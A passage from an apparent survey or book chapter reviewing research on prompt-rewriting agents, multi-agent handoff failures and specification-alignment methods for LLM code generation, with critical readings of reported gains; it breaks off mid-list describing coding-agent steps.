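Most developers can't adjust a model's attention, because they control only the text they send it. They can, however, have one model call work on the prompt before another carries it out. Such a *preprocessing agent* can do four quite different jobs. With the ferry request (three bullet points on a safety review, for someone who hasn't read it, without the company's name), they might look like this:

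- *Restating.* The agent puts the request in clearer words, such as "Write a three-point summary of the attached review for a newcomer, and leave out the operator's name."
- *Splitting.* It turns the request into smaller tasks, so that one call picks out the main findings, another writes the bullets and a third checks them for names.
- *Listing constraints.* It sets out the requirements one by one: three bullets, no company name, no unexplained abbreviations.
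- *Filling gaps.* It searches the user's earlier messages or files, finds that the summary is for an investor, and adds this to the request.

The oldest of these methods restate the prompt or split it into parts. Least-to-most prompting (2022) has a model break a hard question into simpler ones and answer them in order, adding each answer to the next prompt. Decomposed Prompting (2022) sends each kind of subtask to its own specialised prompt. Both are mainly for problems too hard to solve in one step. Rephrase and Respond (2023) targets misunderstanding more directly by having the model reword a question before answering it.

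### What a rewrite can add

Let I be the user's intent, C the prompt and M the agent's rewrite. H again stands for the information about the intent that a reader still lacks, in bits. If the agent has nothing to go on except the prompt, then

H(I | M) ≥ H(I | C).

This follows from the *data processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory. Anyone who has the prompt could produce the same rewrite and then do whatever its reader does, so the prompt must be at least as useful as the rewrite. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the same argument to the messages that agents send each other. An ideal reader of the message can't make fewer errors than an ideal reader of everything the sender knew.

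Suppose the ferry summary is equally likely to be for an investor or a passenger, so the reader of the prompt lacks one bit of information. An agent that guesses and adds "for an investor" makes the request sound complete, but it is right only half the time, and the reader still lacks one bit. If the agent instead checks the user's calendar and finds a meeting that makes the investor 95% likely, it can pass that evidence on in the rewritten prompt, which reduces the missing information to 0.29 bits.

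Real models aren't ideal readers, though, so a rewrite can help without adding any information. Suppose the ban on the company's name is in the middle of a long forwarded email, and the model takes it into account 70% of the time. An agent that only restates the request might include the ban 90% of the time. If the answering model then takes the ban into account in 98% of the short restatements that include it, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.98, or 88%. But if the agent missed the ban as often as the answering model did, the rate would be 0.7 × 0.98, or 69%, slightly worse than with no agent.

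So the agent has to interpret the prompt more accurately than the model it is helping. It could do so because it is a stronger model, or because interpreting the prompt is its only task. The second reason is plausible, since Gemma nearly always recognised conflicts between instructions when Kariyappa and Suh asked it only about those conflicts.

A rewrite can also make matters worse by hiding an ambiguity from the model that answers. Suppose the user attaches two safety reviews, and the agent guesses that "this report" means the newer one. It writes "Summarise the 2026 review in three bullet points" and passes that on with only the 2026 file. The answering model can't detect the ambiguity from this input, as the agent could have from the original, so it has no reason to ask a question or mention the other review. If the agent guesses wrong one time in five, the summary will cover the wrong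 review just as often. Sending the original prompt and both files along with the rewrite would avoid this, but it would also bring back whatever made the prompt hard to read.

Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *Asking Questions the Right Way*. They point out that rewriting methods "cannot supply a constraint the user never stated", and regard any attempt to infer one as hallucination. This is right about the investor but too strict in general. The man who wanted to wash his car never stated that he had to bring the car, but an agent that adds this requirement isn't inventing it, because his goal implies it.

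### The Mediator

Liu and colleagues built their Mediator for instructions that arrive in pieces over several messages. It reads the whole conversation and writes one complete request in the user's voice, and the answering model works from that request. The Mediator follows a short list of rules, which the researchers produced as follows:

1. They took five questions of each type that the model had failed in pieces but answered correctly as a single prompt.
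2. They paired one failed conversation about each question with the full prompt for it.
3. Another model, the Refiner, compared the pairs and wrote general rules for turning such conversations into such prompts.
4. They gave the rules to the Mediator and removed those questions from the test.

The scores are averages over Python functions, database queries, software commands and maths problems, with five runs of each:

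| Model | Full prompt | In pieces | In pieces, with the Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The Mediator closed between 55% and 62% of the gap. It helped most with software commands, where scores rose by 40 to 46 points, and least with maths for the two stronger models, whose scores rose by 11 and 7.5 points.

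The way the Refiner learns its rules surely favours the Mediator. The examples come from the same benchmark as the test, with the same simulated user and the same style of full prompt. Its rules include stripping out phrases such as "Oh", "actually" and "by the way", and putting the core question last, unchanged. Removing the example questions from the test keeps the system from learning their answers, but it still learns how the simulated user talks and what the benchmark's prompts look like. A company wouldn't have a correct full prompt to pair with each failed conversation. Liu and colleagues suggest using cases where a real user rephrased a request until it worked, but they tested only the artificial pairs. They also acknowledge that the benchmark's users all behave in much the same way.

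They also tried two simpler aids on GPT-4o-mini. A summary of the conversation raised the model's average score from 53.6 to only 54.7 and lowered its score on database queries. Mem0, which stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, raised the average to 56.5.

The Mediator may do better than a summary largely because its rules require it to ignore the AI's replies, whose wrong guesses an ordinary summary can carry over. If so, deleting those replies, which worked well with GPT-5-mini, might help as much. Liu and colleagues don't compare the Mediator with deletion, so it is unclear how much the rewriting itself contributes. Deletion takes less compute, since the Mediator needs an extra call that reads the entire conversation.

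### Editing a list of constraints

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following*, tested an agent that works only on the constraints and leaves the main task unchanged. They used 500 prompts from InfoBench, a test where each prompt has yes-or-no questions for marking the answer, such as "Is the generated text a post title?" A model turned each question into an instruction ("Ensure the generated text is a post title"), and the researchers added the list of instructions to the prompt.

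This step alone raised average compliance from 81.9% to 91.6% for Mixtral 8x7B and from 82.6% to 91.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. A group of agents then tried to improve the list:

1. The answering model writes three answers.
2. Llama 3.3 70B scores every answer from 0 to 10 on each constraint.
3. A planner looks at how the scores have changed and proposes three different edits. An edit can reword a constraint, split it, merge it with others or change the order.
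4. An editor makes the changes, and the cycle begins again, for at most five rounds. The system keeps the list with the highest score.

The editing added another 5.4 percentage points for Mixtral and 4.6 for Llama.

The list that produced the large gain is the marking scheme in different words, so it shows the model exactly what the judge will check. Purpura and colleagues reply that a language model wrote the judge's questions from the prompts, so an agent could do the same for any new prompt. That's true, but a new list wouldn't match the marking as closely. If it left out a requirement, the editing agents couldn't restore it, because they can't add constraints.

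I'm more doubtful about the gain from editing. The system returns the original list if no edited one beats it, so the reported score can't go down. Because the answers vary at random, some lists will score well by luck. If luck moves a list's score by about 4 points (one standard deviation), the best of seven equally good lists will score about 5 points above the average. Scoring the winning lists again on fresh answers would remove this effect, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

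When the researchers hid the scores from the planner, the share of prompts that improved fell only from 41.1% to 38.1% for Mixtral, and from 35.2% to 34.4% for Llama. The planner did almost as well without knowing which constraints had failed, as one would expect if much of the gain came from having several tries. The judge is another weak point, since it agreed with two human markers about 80% of the time, while they agreed with each other 96% of the time.

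A gain of this kind can also disappear when the answers are marked better, as happened when researchers used paired prompts like the couch and the lamp to test the listing of conditions.

### A prompt builder with four test users

Asking the user fills a gap more reliably than guessing, and Sankar and colleagues built PAWNI, a prompt-writing system they described in August 2026, around asking. Its eight agents gather advice on the kind of task, question the user and draft a prompt. They test the draft by generating an answer from it and having several models judge that answer against what the user asked for. The agents then revise the prompt until it covers a checklist of 18 elements.

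Four people worked on four complex tasks with and without PAWNI. Their prompts contained 42% of the assessed elements when they wrote alone and 91% when they used PAWNI. With PAWNI, each person got a satisfactory answer from the first prompt, whereas alone they needed one to twelve attempts. Their ratings of how demanding they found the work fell from 39.6 to 21.7 on a standard scale.

A system that works through a checklist will produce prompts that cover it, so the rise to 91% mainly confirms that PAWNI runs as designed. The number of attempts doesn't include the questions that users had to answer beforehand. The comparison also can't separate the value of those questions from that of the rewriting. Sankar and colleagues call their results exploratory and warn against generalising from them, which seems right for a study of four people.

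### Restating a problem before solving it

Jang and colleagues suggested in May 2025 that an agent that restates the prompt might help with altered puzzles, but they didn't test it. The only remedies they tested were adding hints to the prompt and stopping the model's reasoning early.

Cutting Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens raised its score on altered AIME problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 73% to 29%, so anyone using early stopping would have to know in advance which problems were altered.

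Restatement shouldn't have that drawback, but a restating agent that runs on the same model as the solving call may misread the prompt in the same way. If it took "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" for a typo, it would leave the sentence out, and the solving call would receive an ordinary Tower of Hanoi problem.

Tran and Kiela tested something close to restatement, although for another purpose. They gave four models questions that required connecting several facts, and told them to look for ambiguities in each question, propose interpretations and choose one before answering. With a limit of 2,000 reasoning tokens, the instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on one set of questions from 41.2% to 44.9%, but lowered Qwen3-30B's from 27.1% to 23.9%. Averaged over all four models and two sets of questions, the score was 42.1% without the instruction and 42.0% with it.

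They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash fully reword 1,175 questions to see whether models had memorised the originals. Its own accuracy rose from 33.1% to 35.8% on the reworded questions. A rule-based script that only swapped phrases, such as "founded" for "established", lowered its accuracy slightly, to 32.6%. The 2.7-point gain could be chance with this many questions. Most of the questions were hard because of the facts they required and probably left little room for misreading, so neither result is strong evidence about unclear prompts.

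### Splitting with equal computation

Systems with several agents usually generate more text than a single model, and extra reasoning often improves answers by itself. To separate this effect from that of using several agents, Tran and Kiela gave a single model and five multi-agent designs the same total limit on reasoning tokens. Two of the designs split the question, one into a sequence of steps and the other into subtasks that agents work on in parallel. In the other three, every agent gets the whole question and, depending on the design, takes on a role, debates another agent or writes an independent answer.

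These are average accuracies over four models and two sets of questions:

| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Split into a sequence | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Split into parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Different roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Independent answers | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

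The single model did badly at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela point out that this is too few for any useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, the designs that showed every agent the whole question had nearly caught up with it, while the two that split the question still scored about 3 to 4 points lower. Splitting the question seems to hurt performance in a way that more computation doesn't fix.

On the harder set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in 124 cases only when it worked as a single model, and in 72 cases only when it worked as a sequence of agents. Judging by the reasoning traces, in the 124 cases the single model stayed closer to the wording of the question, while the sequence explored more and drifted away from it. In the 72 cases, the single model seems to have considered too few possibilities, and the sequence's wider search helped.

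Splitting did do better than a single model when the text was badly damaged. Tran and Kiela replaced some of the words in Qwen3-30B's input with random ones. The single model did better with 30% of the words replaced, but the sequence of agents did clearly better at 70%. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, which compares ideal readers. A model that can't make full use of its input may benefit from help in sorting it. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, which is closer to a messy real prompt, the single model still did better. *PACE* (2026) lists other situations in which several agents can avoid the limit, such as tasks that need separate contexts, several external tools at once or isolated places to run code.

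The experiment has weaknesses. The reasoning token counts reported for Gemini are only approximate, and models could use fewer tokens than the limit allowed. The models in the main comparison date from 2025. The experiment also used factual questions, so it can't show whether splitting helps with a request that has ten separate requirements.

Vasileva tested newer models on requests of that kind, although she asked them to plan within a single call and didn't pass the parts to separate agents. Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each answered with and without an instruction to plan first, under the same token limit. With k constraints, the average share that they met followed these formulas:

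- without a plan: 93.0% × 0.948^(k−1)
- with a plan: 90.2% × 0.952^(k−1)

At eight constraints, both come to 64%. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with a plan. The share of its answers that met every constraint fell below half at seven constraints with a plan and at eight without one. Claude and GPT-5.5 always wrote the plan, so they weren't ignoring the instruction. DeepSeek wrote one only 56% of the time. A larger token limit helped DeepSeek more than planning did, raising its threshold from three constraints to five.

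Retrying helped more. In a separate test, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick wrote five answers to each prompt, and Vasileva counted a prompt as solved if any answer met every constraint. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at least once in 83% of cases (1 − 0.7⁵), a gain of 53 points. The largest actual gains were 22 to 24 points. The answers were nearly all different, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. Having a model check and revise its answer raised the share of fully correct answers by 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude. Retries and revision let models handle one or two more constraints before most of their answers failed.

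Vasileva's prompts state every constraint plainly, so the results don't show that planning is useless against misreading. A plan can do little for a model that correctly interprets an instruction to write exactly 50 words but produces 48.

### What goes missing between agents

Each time one agent hands work to another, a requirement can drop out. If a given requirement has a 5% chance of being lost at each of four handoffs, it has a 19% chance of never reaching the last agent.

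In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures in more than 1,600 records of work by seven multi-agent systems. They sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the result. The types include disobeying the task specification, failing to ask for clarification and withholding information from another agent. The models they studied, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old.

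Later papers often repeat figures from an early version of this work. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, attributes 41.8% of the failures to "specification issues". That category also includes agents that repeat steps or fail to stop when they should, so the figure isn't the share of failures in which agents misread the task. The frequencies have also changed since that version, which is why *Maat* (2026) omits them.

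*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same 14 types to its own agents. Ignoring explicit instructions accounts for 11.8%, drifting off the task for 7.4% and going ahead despite an ambiguity for 6.8%. Repeating steps is more common than any of these, at 15.7%. Agents withheld information in only 0.8% of cases, so in this system at least, they mishandled the specification more often than they failed to pass it on.

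The problem may be worse when each agent keeps its own private information, because an agent that has only its own part of a request can't compare it with the whole. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adapts the classification to such teams and treats "scope distortion" as a more acute form of disobeying the task specification. *Maat* proposes having ordinary code check each agent's output against a fixed statement of the requirements at every handoff. This is the same precaution as sending the original prompt along with a rewrite, but a program does the comparison.

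### What the extra calls cost

The gains below come from different tests and models, so they aren't directly comparable, but the amounts of extra work differ enough to matter:

| Method | Extra work | Reported gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | A call that rewrites the conversation | 20 to 24 |
| Adding a list of constraints | Short calls to write the list | 9 to 10 |
| Editing the list | Up to five rounds of edits, answers and scoring | About 5 more |
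| Planning first | A longer answer | None |
| Checking and revising | A second call | 0 to 12 |
| Five attempts | Four more answers and a reliable checker | 22 to 24 at most |

Editing the list takes by far the most computation. With five constraints, a single round that tries three edits involves nine answers and 45 scores, and a model almost nine times as large as Llama 3.1 8B does most of this work. This might be worthwhile for a prompt that a company will use thousands of times, but hardly for a single question.

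Repairing the answer is often simpler than changing the prompt. Elder and colleagues had models rewrite drafts that broke some of their instructions. Given ten instructions, Llama 3.3 70B followed 66% of them in its drafts and 70% after it wrote five revisions and a model chose the best. This worked better than choosing among five new answers. Splitting was again inefficient, because giving each broken instruction its own rewriting call and then merging the results used much more computation for a small gain.

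The weakest part of this process was the judge, a model that was right only 73% of the time about whether an answer followed an instruction. When a program chose among the revisions instead, compliance rose to 75%. So for requirements that a program can check, a better checker would have raised compliance more than the five revisions did with a model as judge.

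## Misread specifications in short programs

Short programming exercises usually come with reliable tests, written before any model starts work, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. A program that runs without crashing but returns the wrong outputs may be a good solution to a different task, as with a function that computed the area of a triangle when the exercise was to compute the volume of a prism. Code specifies each step, so a reader can often work out which task the model acted on.

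A failed test still doesn't prove a misreading, because the model may have chosen the right task but used a faulty method. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a language model classified about 7,000 errors that 83 models made on 35 datasets, including HumanEval and MBPP. "Specification misinterpretation" ranked fifth of 17 error types, behind faulty logic, missing elements, miscalculation and misidentification. The category also includes wrongly formatted inputs, so its rank is only a rough guide to how common misreading is.

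### Tests that ask for more than the prompt

The test may also be at fault. The best evidence comes from larger tasks, in which a model repairs a reported bug in an existing project and hidden tests check the repair. These tests usually come from the change that originally fixed the bug. In one case, a bug report described a date form that crashes when someone submits a very large year. To pass the hidden test, the repaired code must return exactly "0-0-0", a value that does not appear in the report. A programmer who returned the date as submitted, as the form already does with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

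Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, call a test overspecified if it would reject some correct solution that a competent developer might write from the specification alone. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol apply this definition, and flagged a task only when both models agreed. On tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The pair then flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for this problem, and 35% of the public tasks in the newer SWE-bench Pro.

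Claude then loosened the flagged tests, and 61% of 2,186 failed solutions passed. That figure probably overstates how many were correct, since looser tests also let some wrong solutions through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks passed.

Faulty tests are most common in tasks that models keep failing. The pair flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best systems solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those systems solved. Anyone who collects persistent failures to study misreading will therefore also collect many bad tests.

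### Tasks that every model failed

*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 865 short programming tasks, with one attempt at each. All six models failed the same 114 tasks: one from HumanEval, two from MBPP, 35 from LiveCodeBench and 76 from BigCodeBench-Hard, where programs have to use outside software libraries.

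Complicated code explains only some of these failures. Sharifloo and colleagues measured the reference solutions in six ways, including length, branching and nesting. On LiveCodeBench, more models failed the tasks with more complex solutions, and a single measure accounted for up to 32% of the variation. The link was weak on the other three collections. This is unsurprising for HumanEval and MBPP, because the models solved nearly every task, which left little variation to explain.

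All six models failed only one HumanEval task, number 132, which gives the model a string of square brackets and asks whether it contains a valid subsequence with at least one nested pair. A subsequence may skip characters, so `[][][]` qualifies because its first, third, fourth and sixth characters spell `[[]]`. Sharifloo and colleagues report that every model treated the task as the familiar exercise of checking whether brackets balance. Other models similarly solved the Tower of Hanoi when told not to.

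Their account of the error is less certain, though. The programs answered "yes" as soon as they found a pair inside an open bracket, so they would accept `(()`, whose outer bracket never closes. That string has no complete nested pair under either reading of the task, so the mistake could be a careless shortcut.

The researchers found this kind of wrong classification in 45 of the 114 tasks, flawed algorithms in 67, formatting mistakes in 42 and mishandled edge cases in 29. Some tasks had more than one of these problems.

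Many BigCodeBench-Hard prompts are vaguer than their tests. A prompt may specify a table without naming its columns, while the test requires particular names. Llama 3.3 70B failed 101 of the 148 tasks, the fewest of the six models, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed 109. On LiveCodeBench, however, Llama failed nearly twice as many tasks as Claude. Llama often succeeded on BigCodeBench-Hard by taking the prompt literally. In a task about the addresses in a computer network, Claude skipped the two that networks conventionally reserve, while Llama went through them all, as instructed. Claude misread the prompt as worded, but a network engineer might well have preferred its program.

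### Misreadings in the reasoning before the code

Finished code doesn't show where an error began. In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of errors in the reasoning traces of o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The tasks were 230 Python functions from real projects and 111 feature requests from SWE-bench. The models wrote 1,023 programs, and annotators examined the traces behind the 813 that failed.

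They attributed 53.6% of the problems to prompts that were unclear or lacked context, and 40.1% to the model. Of the problems attributed to the model, 35.8% were misunderstandings of explicit requirements (about 14% of all problems) and 59.7% were missed implied requirements (about 24% of all problems).

The model misunderstood an explicit requirement for one function, which had to turn fragments of file paths into search patterns and leave existing patterns unchanged. The text "pp:root/somedir" was already a pattern, but in its trace the model recognised patterns only by symbols such as * and ?, so it would have altered this one.

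The paper's example of a missed implied requirement is a function that saves a settings file. The trace never creates the folder for the file, but the prompt says to create any folders needed, so this requirement was explicit too. The same function has a better example of an implied requirement. If the file exists and the program may not overwrite it, the program has to stop, and the researchers argue that it should also raise an error so that the user knows. The trace exits without raising one.

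The line between an unclear prompt and a misreading is just as uncertain. In another task, the program had to remove the separator, such as a slash, from the end of folder names. When there were two separators, the trace removed both, but the test required removing only one. Zhang and colleagues blame the prompt, but it refers to "the" separator character, in the singular.

The annotators also knew which programs had failed and could see the reference solutions. In DeepSeek-R1's traces for the 230 functions, they found a fault in all 160 that led to failures and in none of the 70 that led to successes. This perfect match suggests that hindsight influenced their judgement.

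Some programs were wrong even when the reasoning trace was correct. The paper reports that this happened after 18.5% of correct traces, though the counts in its table (56 of 241) give 23%. These are execution failures, which better reading of the specification wouldn't have prevented.

### Four ways to correct the reading

*Specification alignment* tries to make a model's reading of a programming task match what the task requires. An agent that only rewrites a prompt cannot test its version. The four methods below run programs, use their behaviour as evidence of how the model read the task, and revise the description accordingly.

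SpecFix, from Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, starts like ClarifyGPT, by sampling programs (20 of them) and grouping those that behave alike. It then uses the worked examples in the description to choose between the groups. Let p_c be the share of programs in group c, and e_c the share of the examples that the group gets right:

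- semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c
- example consistency = Σ p_c × e_c

The aim is an entropy of 0, where all programs behave alike, and a consistency of 1, where they all match the examples. SpecFix picks the largest group of programs that passes every example. If no group does, it has the model correct a program until it passes. The model then makes the smallest change to the description that allows the chosen behaviour and rules out the rest. The cycle runs up to three times.

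One description called for a program that deletes "repeating" connections from a network. All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs kept one copy of each repeated connection, but the example showed that every copy should be deleted. This is the semantic collapse that Richter and Papadakis describe, and a check for disagreement among the programs would have missed it. SpecFix used the example to detect the error and added an instruction to keep only connections that appear exactly once.

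Specine, from Tian and Chen (2026), in *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, works backwards from wrong code:

1. One agent writes a program and another writes tests from the description. If the program passes these and the public tests that come with the problem, Specine returns it.
2. Otherwise, a third agent reads only the code and writes down the task that it appears to solve.
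3. A fourth agent compares this recovered specification with the original description. It adds clarifications of one or more of ten kinds, such as the purpose, the output format or an explanation of the examples.
4. The model writes a new program from the expanded description. Specine keeps the clarifications if the program passes more tests, and repeats the process up to ten times.

Step 2 rests on the assumption that wrong code reflects a misreading, but the model may have understood the problem and chosen a bad algorithm. In one case, clarifying the purpose raised the share of hidden tests passed from 0% to 78%, which looks like a corrected misreading. The last increase, from 80% to 100%, came from "hints or tips", a category that can include recommended algorithms. Tian and Chen conclude that the model now fully perceived the specification, but the hints may just have helped it with the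 solution.

REA-Coder, also from 2026, checks the model's understanding of the description before the model writes any code. The model writes up to 20 questions about the description and answers them, and REA-Coder clarifies the description if any answers are wrong. After the model has written a program, REA-Coder hides parts of the description and has the model restore them from the code. If the restored text differs from the original, the code probably departs from that part of the description, and the next round emphasizes what was missed. In one problem, the program had to print the number of bonds between atoms 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 1. The model's program printed the last two in the wrong order, and this second check exposed the mistake.

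BeSpec, from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BeSpec*, avoids predicting complete answers, which can be as hard as solving the problem:

1. The model turns the description into numbered clauses and predicts behaviours that a correct program should show, such as printing only "YES" or "NO".
2. It writes up to 20 programs, and BeSpec runs them on inputs whose right answers it doesn't know.
3. If a program violates a prediction, BeSpec checks whether the original description really requires that behaviour. It consults the public examples, then agreement among programs that pass them, and finally a separate judge model.
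4. It decides whether the clauses or the code caused the violation. Only a faulty clause leads to a rewrite and new programs, for at most three rounds.
5. It returns the program that passes the public examples and shows the most predicted behaviours.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player tries to erase a whole sequence of numbers, but may erase the number at position i only if it isn't divisible by i + 1. With the sequence 1, 3, the player can erase the 1. If the 3 then moves up to position 1, the player can erase it too, because it isn't divisible by 2. If it stays at position 2, the player can't erase it, because it is divisible by 3. BeSpec predicts that the numbers move up, finds programs that contradict this prediction, and adds the rule. Xu and colleagues say that a reader could infer the rule from the examples or from convention, but the two examples they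 print (1, 2, 3 and 7, 7) give "YES" whether or not the numbers move up. At least in the paper's shortened version, the problem is closer to underspecification than to misreading.

The table gives the main results. APPS, CodeContests and xCodeEval contain mostly competition-style problems. The gains are relative to the best rival method, except for SpecFix.

| Method | Models | Problems | Other methods tested | Gain in problems solved |
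|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecFix | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | 3 | 2.3 to 5.6 points over the original description |
| Specine | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, two 7B coding models | APPS, CodeContests, xCodeEval | 10 | 30% on average |
| REA-Coder | DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash | The same three and LiveCodeBench | 8 | 8% to 30%, depending on the problems |
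| BeSpec | Qwen3-Coder-30B, GLM-4.7-Flash, GPT-5 mini | The same four | 9 | 9% to 24%, depending on the model |

Jia and colleagues describe SpecFix's average gain of 4.3% as absolute, but it is relative. In their table, scores rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

### REA-Coder's gains of 210% and 345%

REA-Coder's most striking figures compare it with direct prompting, where the model gets the problem and writes a program. For Qwen3-Coder, the share of problems solved rose by 210% on APPS and by 345% on xCodeEval. These gains belong to the first program after the questions, before any repeated attempts:

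| Model | APPS, direct | First program | Up to ten rounds | xCodeEval, direct | First program | Up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 16.0% | 49.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 43.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.0% | 73.0% | 81.7% | 50.3% | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.3% | 81.0% | 85.0% | 54.7% | 64.0% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0% | 84.3% | 88.3% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 83.3% |

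Qwen3-Coder gained about 33 percentage points on each collection. That is a large gain, but the relative gains look enormous because the starting scores are so low, and those scores are doubtful. Xu and colleagues measured 35.0% on APPS and 28.0% on xCodeEval when they prompted a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder directly, though the model versions and the samples of problems may differ. Measured against their scores, the same first programs would amount to relative gains of only 42% and 54%.

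Misreading is also unlikely to explain a starting score of 16%. In REA-Coder's experiments, a simpler method that has the model reason about the intention before coding raised Qwen3-Coder to 44.0% on APPS and 28.3% on xCodeEval. So on APPS, thinking before coding was enough to get most of the 33-point gain, without any check on how the model had read the task. REA-Coder's questions add more on xCodeEval, where its first program beats the simpler method by about 15 points.

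Public tests and extra attempts can't explain the 210% and 345%, because REA-Coder uses the public tests only after it has written a program. They do affect the final scores, because REA-Coder uses the test results in each of up to ten rounds to determine whether to stop or try again, while direct prompting makes only one attempt. Qwen3-Coder gained another 17 points on APPS and 9 on xCodeEval between the first program and the final one.

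### Better reading or more tries?

A method that writes several programs and keeps one that passes the public tests will score higher even if the model reads the specification no better than before. To attribute the gain to better reading, researchers need to compare the method with one that gets the same number of tries and the same tests.

Specine's ablations, in which Tian and Chen remove or replace one part at a time, come fairly close. These are the results for GPT-4o mini on APPS:

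| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 33.7% |
| Specine without its ten kinds of clarification | 42.7% |
| Specine with clarifications of a random kind | 50.3% |
| Specine without public tests | 51.0% |
| Specine with test results instead of the recovered specification | 52.0% |
| Full Specine | 56.3% |

Specine's central idea is to recover the specification from the code, but replacing that step with ordinary test results removes only 4 of the 23 points gained. Choosing the clarifications at random removes 6. Random clarifications could correct a diagnosed misreading only by luck, so much of the gain seems to come from fuller descriptions and repeated tries. Averaged over all models and problems, raising the limit from one round to ten increases Specine's score by 48%.

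The public tests are also an unusually good guide. The examples in APPS are in prose, so Tian and Chen made three hidden tests per problem public and excluded them from the final evaluation. Only 60% to 73% of the tests the models wrote themselves were correct.

REA-Coder's ablations don't settle whether its two checks help, because no version removes both at once. Qwen3-Coder solves 66.7% of the APPS problems with the full method, 63.0% without the questions before coding, and 59.0% without the hidden-text check. Both reduced versions keep the ten rounds and the public tests. The nearest comparison is Self-Repair, which repeatedly corrects code from test results and solves 49.3%. REA-Coder's 17-point lead suggests that the checks do help, although REA-Coder also uses about six times as many tokens. Xu and colleagues left REA-Coder out of their own comparison because its code wasn't available.

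Xu and colleagues ran the most direct control in their test of BeSpec. On 40 problems per model, they sampled 20 programs from the unrepaired description and chose one by agreement, using two different methods. The control solved about 25% fewer problems than BeSpec with Qwen3-Coder and 27% to 40% fewer with GLM-4.7-Flash, but only 5% to 6% fewer with GPT-5 mini, a gap of one or two problems. BeSpec could also write new programs after each repair, so it had more tries than the control.

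With Qwen3-Coder, BeSpec averaged 44.0% with 20 programs per round and 38.8% with two, while direct prompting scored 19.2%, so most of the gain for this model evidently doesn't come from having a large pool of programs. Removing the predicted behaviours lowered the average to 28.1%, but that version also wrote only one program and had no way to choose between candidates, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of better reading alone.

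SpecFix provides the strongest evidence that a description itself improved, because a model can write a new program from the repaired text without repeating the repair. These single programs beat a majority vote among 20 programs written from the original text by 1.7 to 4.1 points. The repairs also helped other models in 9 of 12 comparisons, which is hard to explain by extra tries. But SpecFix depends heavily on the examples in the description. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, reducing disagreement between programs improved the score by only 0.9%, compared with 4.2% for matching the examples and 6.8% for doing both. A description without examples would probably benefit much less.

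After alignment, few of the remaining failures come from a faulty specification. GPT-5 mini, acting as judge, found omissions or errors in BeSpec's final specification in 37 of 1,063 failures, compared with 143 of 1,252 for Specine and 96 of 1,336 for SpecFix. The 37 don't include every misreading, because if the specification was right but the program calculated something else, the judge counted that as a failure to follow the specification, and some of those programs did a different task from the one in the text. Xu and colleagues didn't classify the failures of direct prompting, so the figures don't show how many misreadings there were to begin with.

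The repairs can introduce new errors. In 120 runs that Xu and colleagues checked, BeSpec improved the specification in 55 and damaged it in 12, usually by adding a false rule or deleting a correct one. In ten runs, all the programs shared the same misreading, and only a public example revealed it. For someone writing a description by hand, adding one or two worked examples takes far fewer tokens than running BeSpec, which used about 30 times as many per problem as direct prompting with GPT-5 mini.

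## Misread requests and project rules in coding agents

The description of a short programming exercise usually contains most of what a model needs, but a coding agent may get only a few sentences about a bug in a project of several hundred thousand lines. It then has to work out the rest of the specification from the code. Many projects also have written rules for agents, which apply to every request even if the user has forgotten them.

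### From a request to a change

A typical coding agent works in five steps:

1. The software around the model, often called the *harness*, puts its own instructions, the project's rules and the user's request into the model's context.
2. The model searches the project and opens the files that look relevant.
3. It decides what to change and where, and sometimes writes down a plan.
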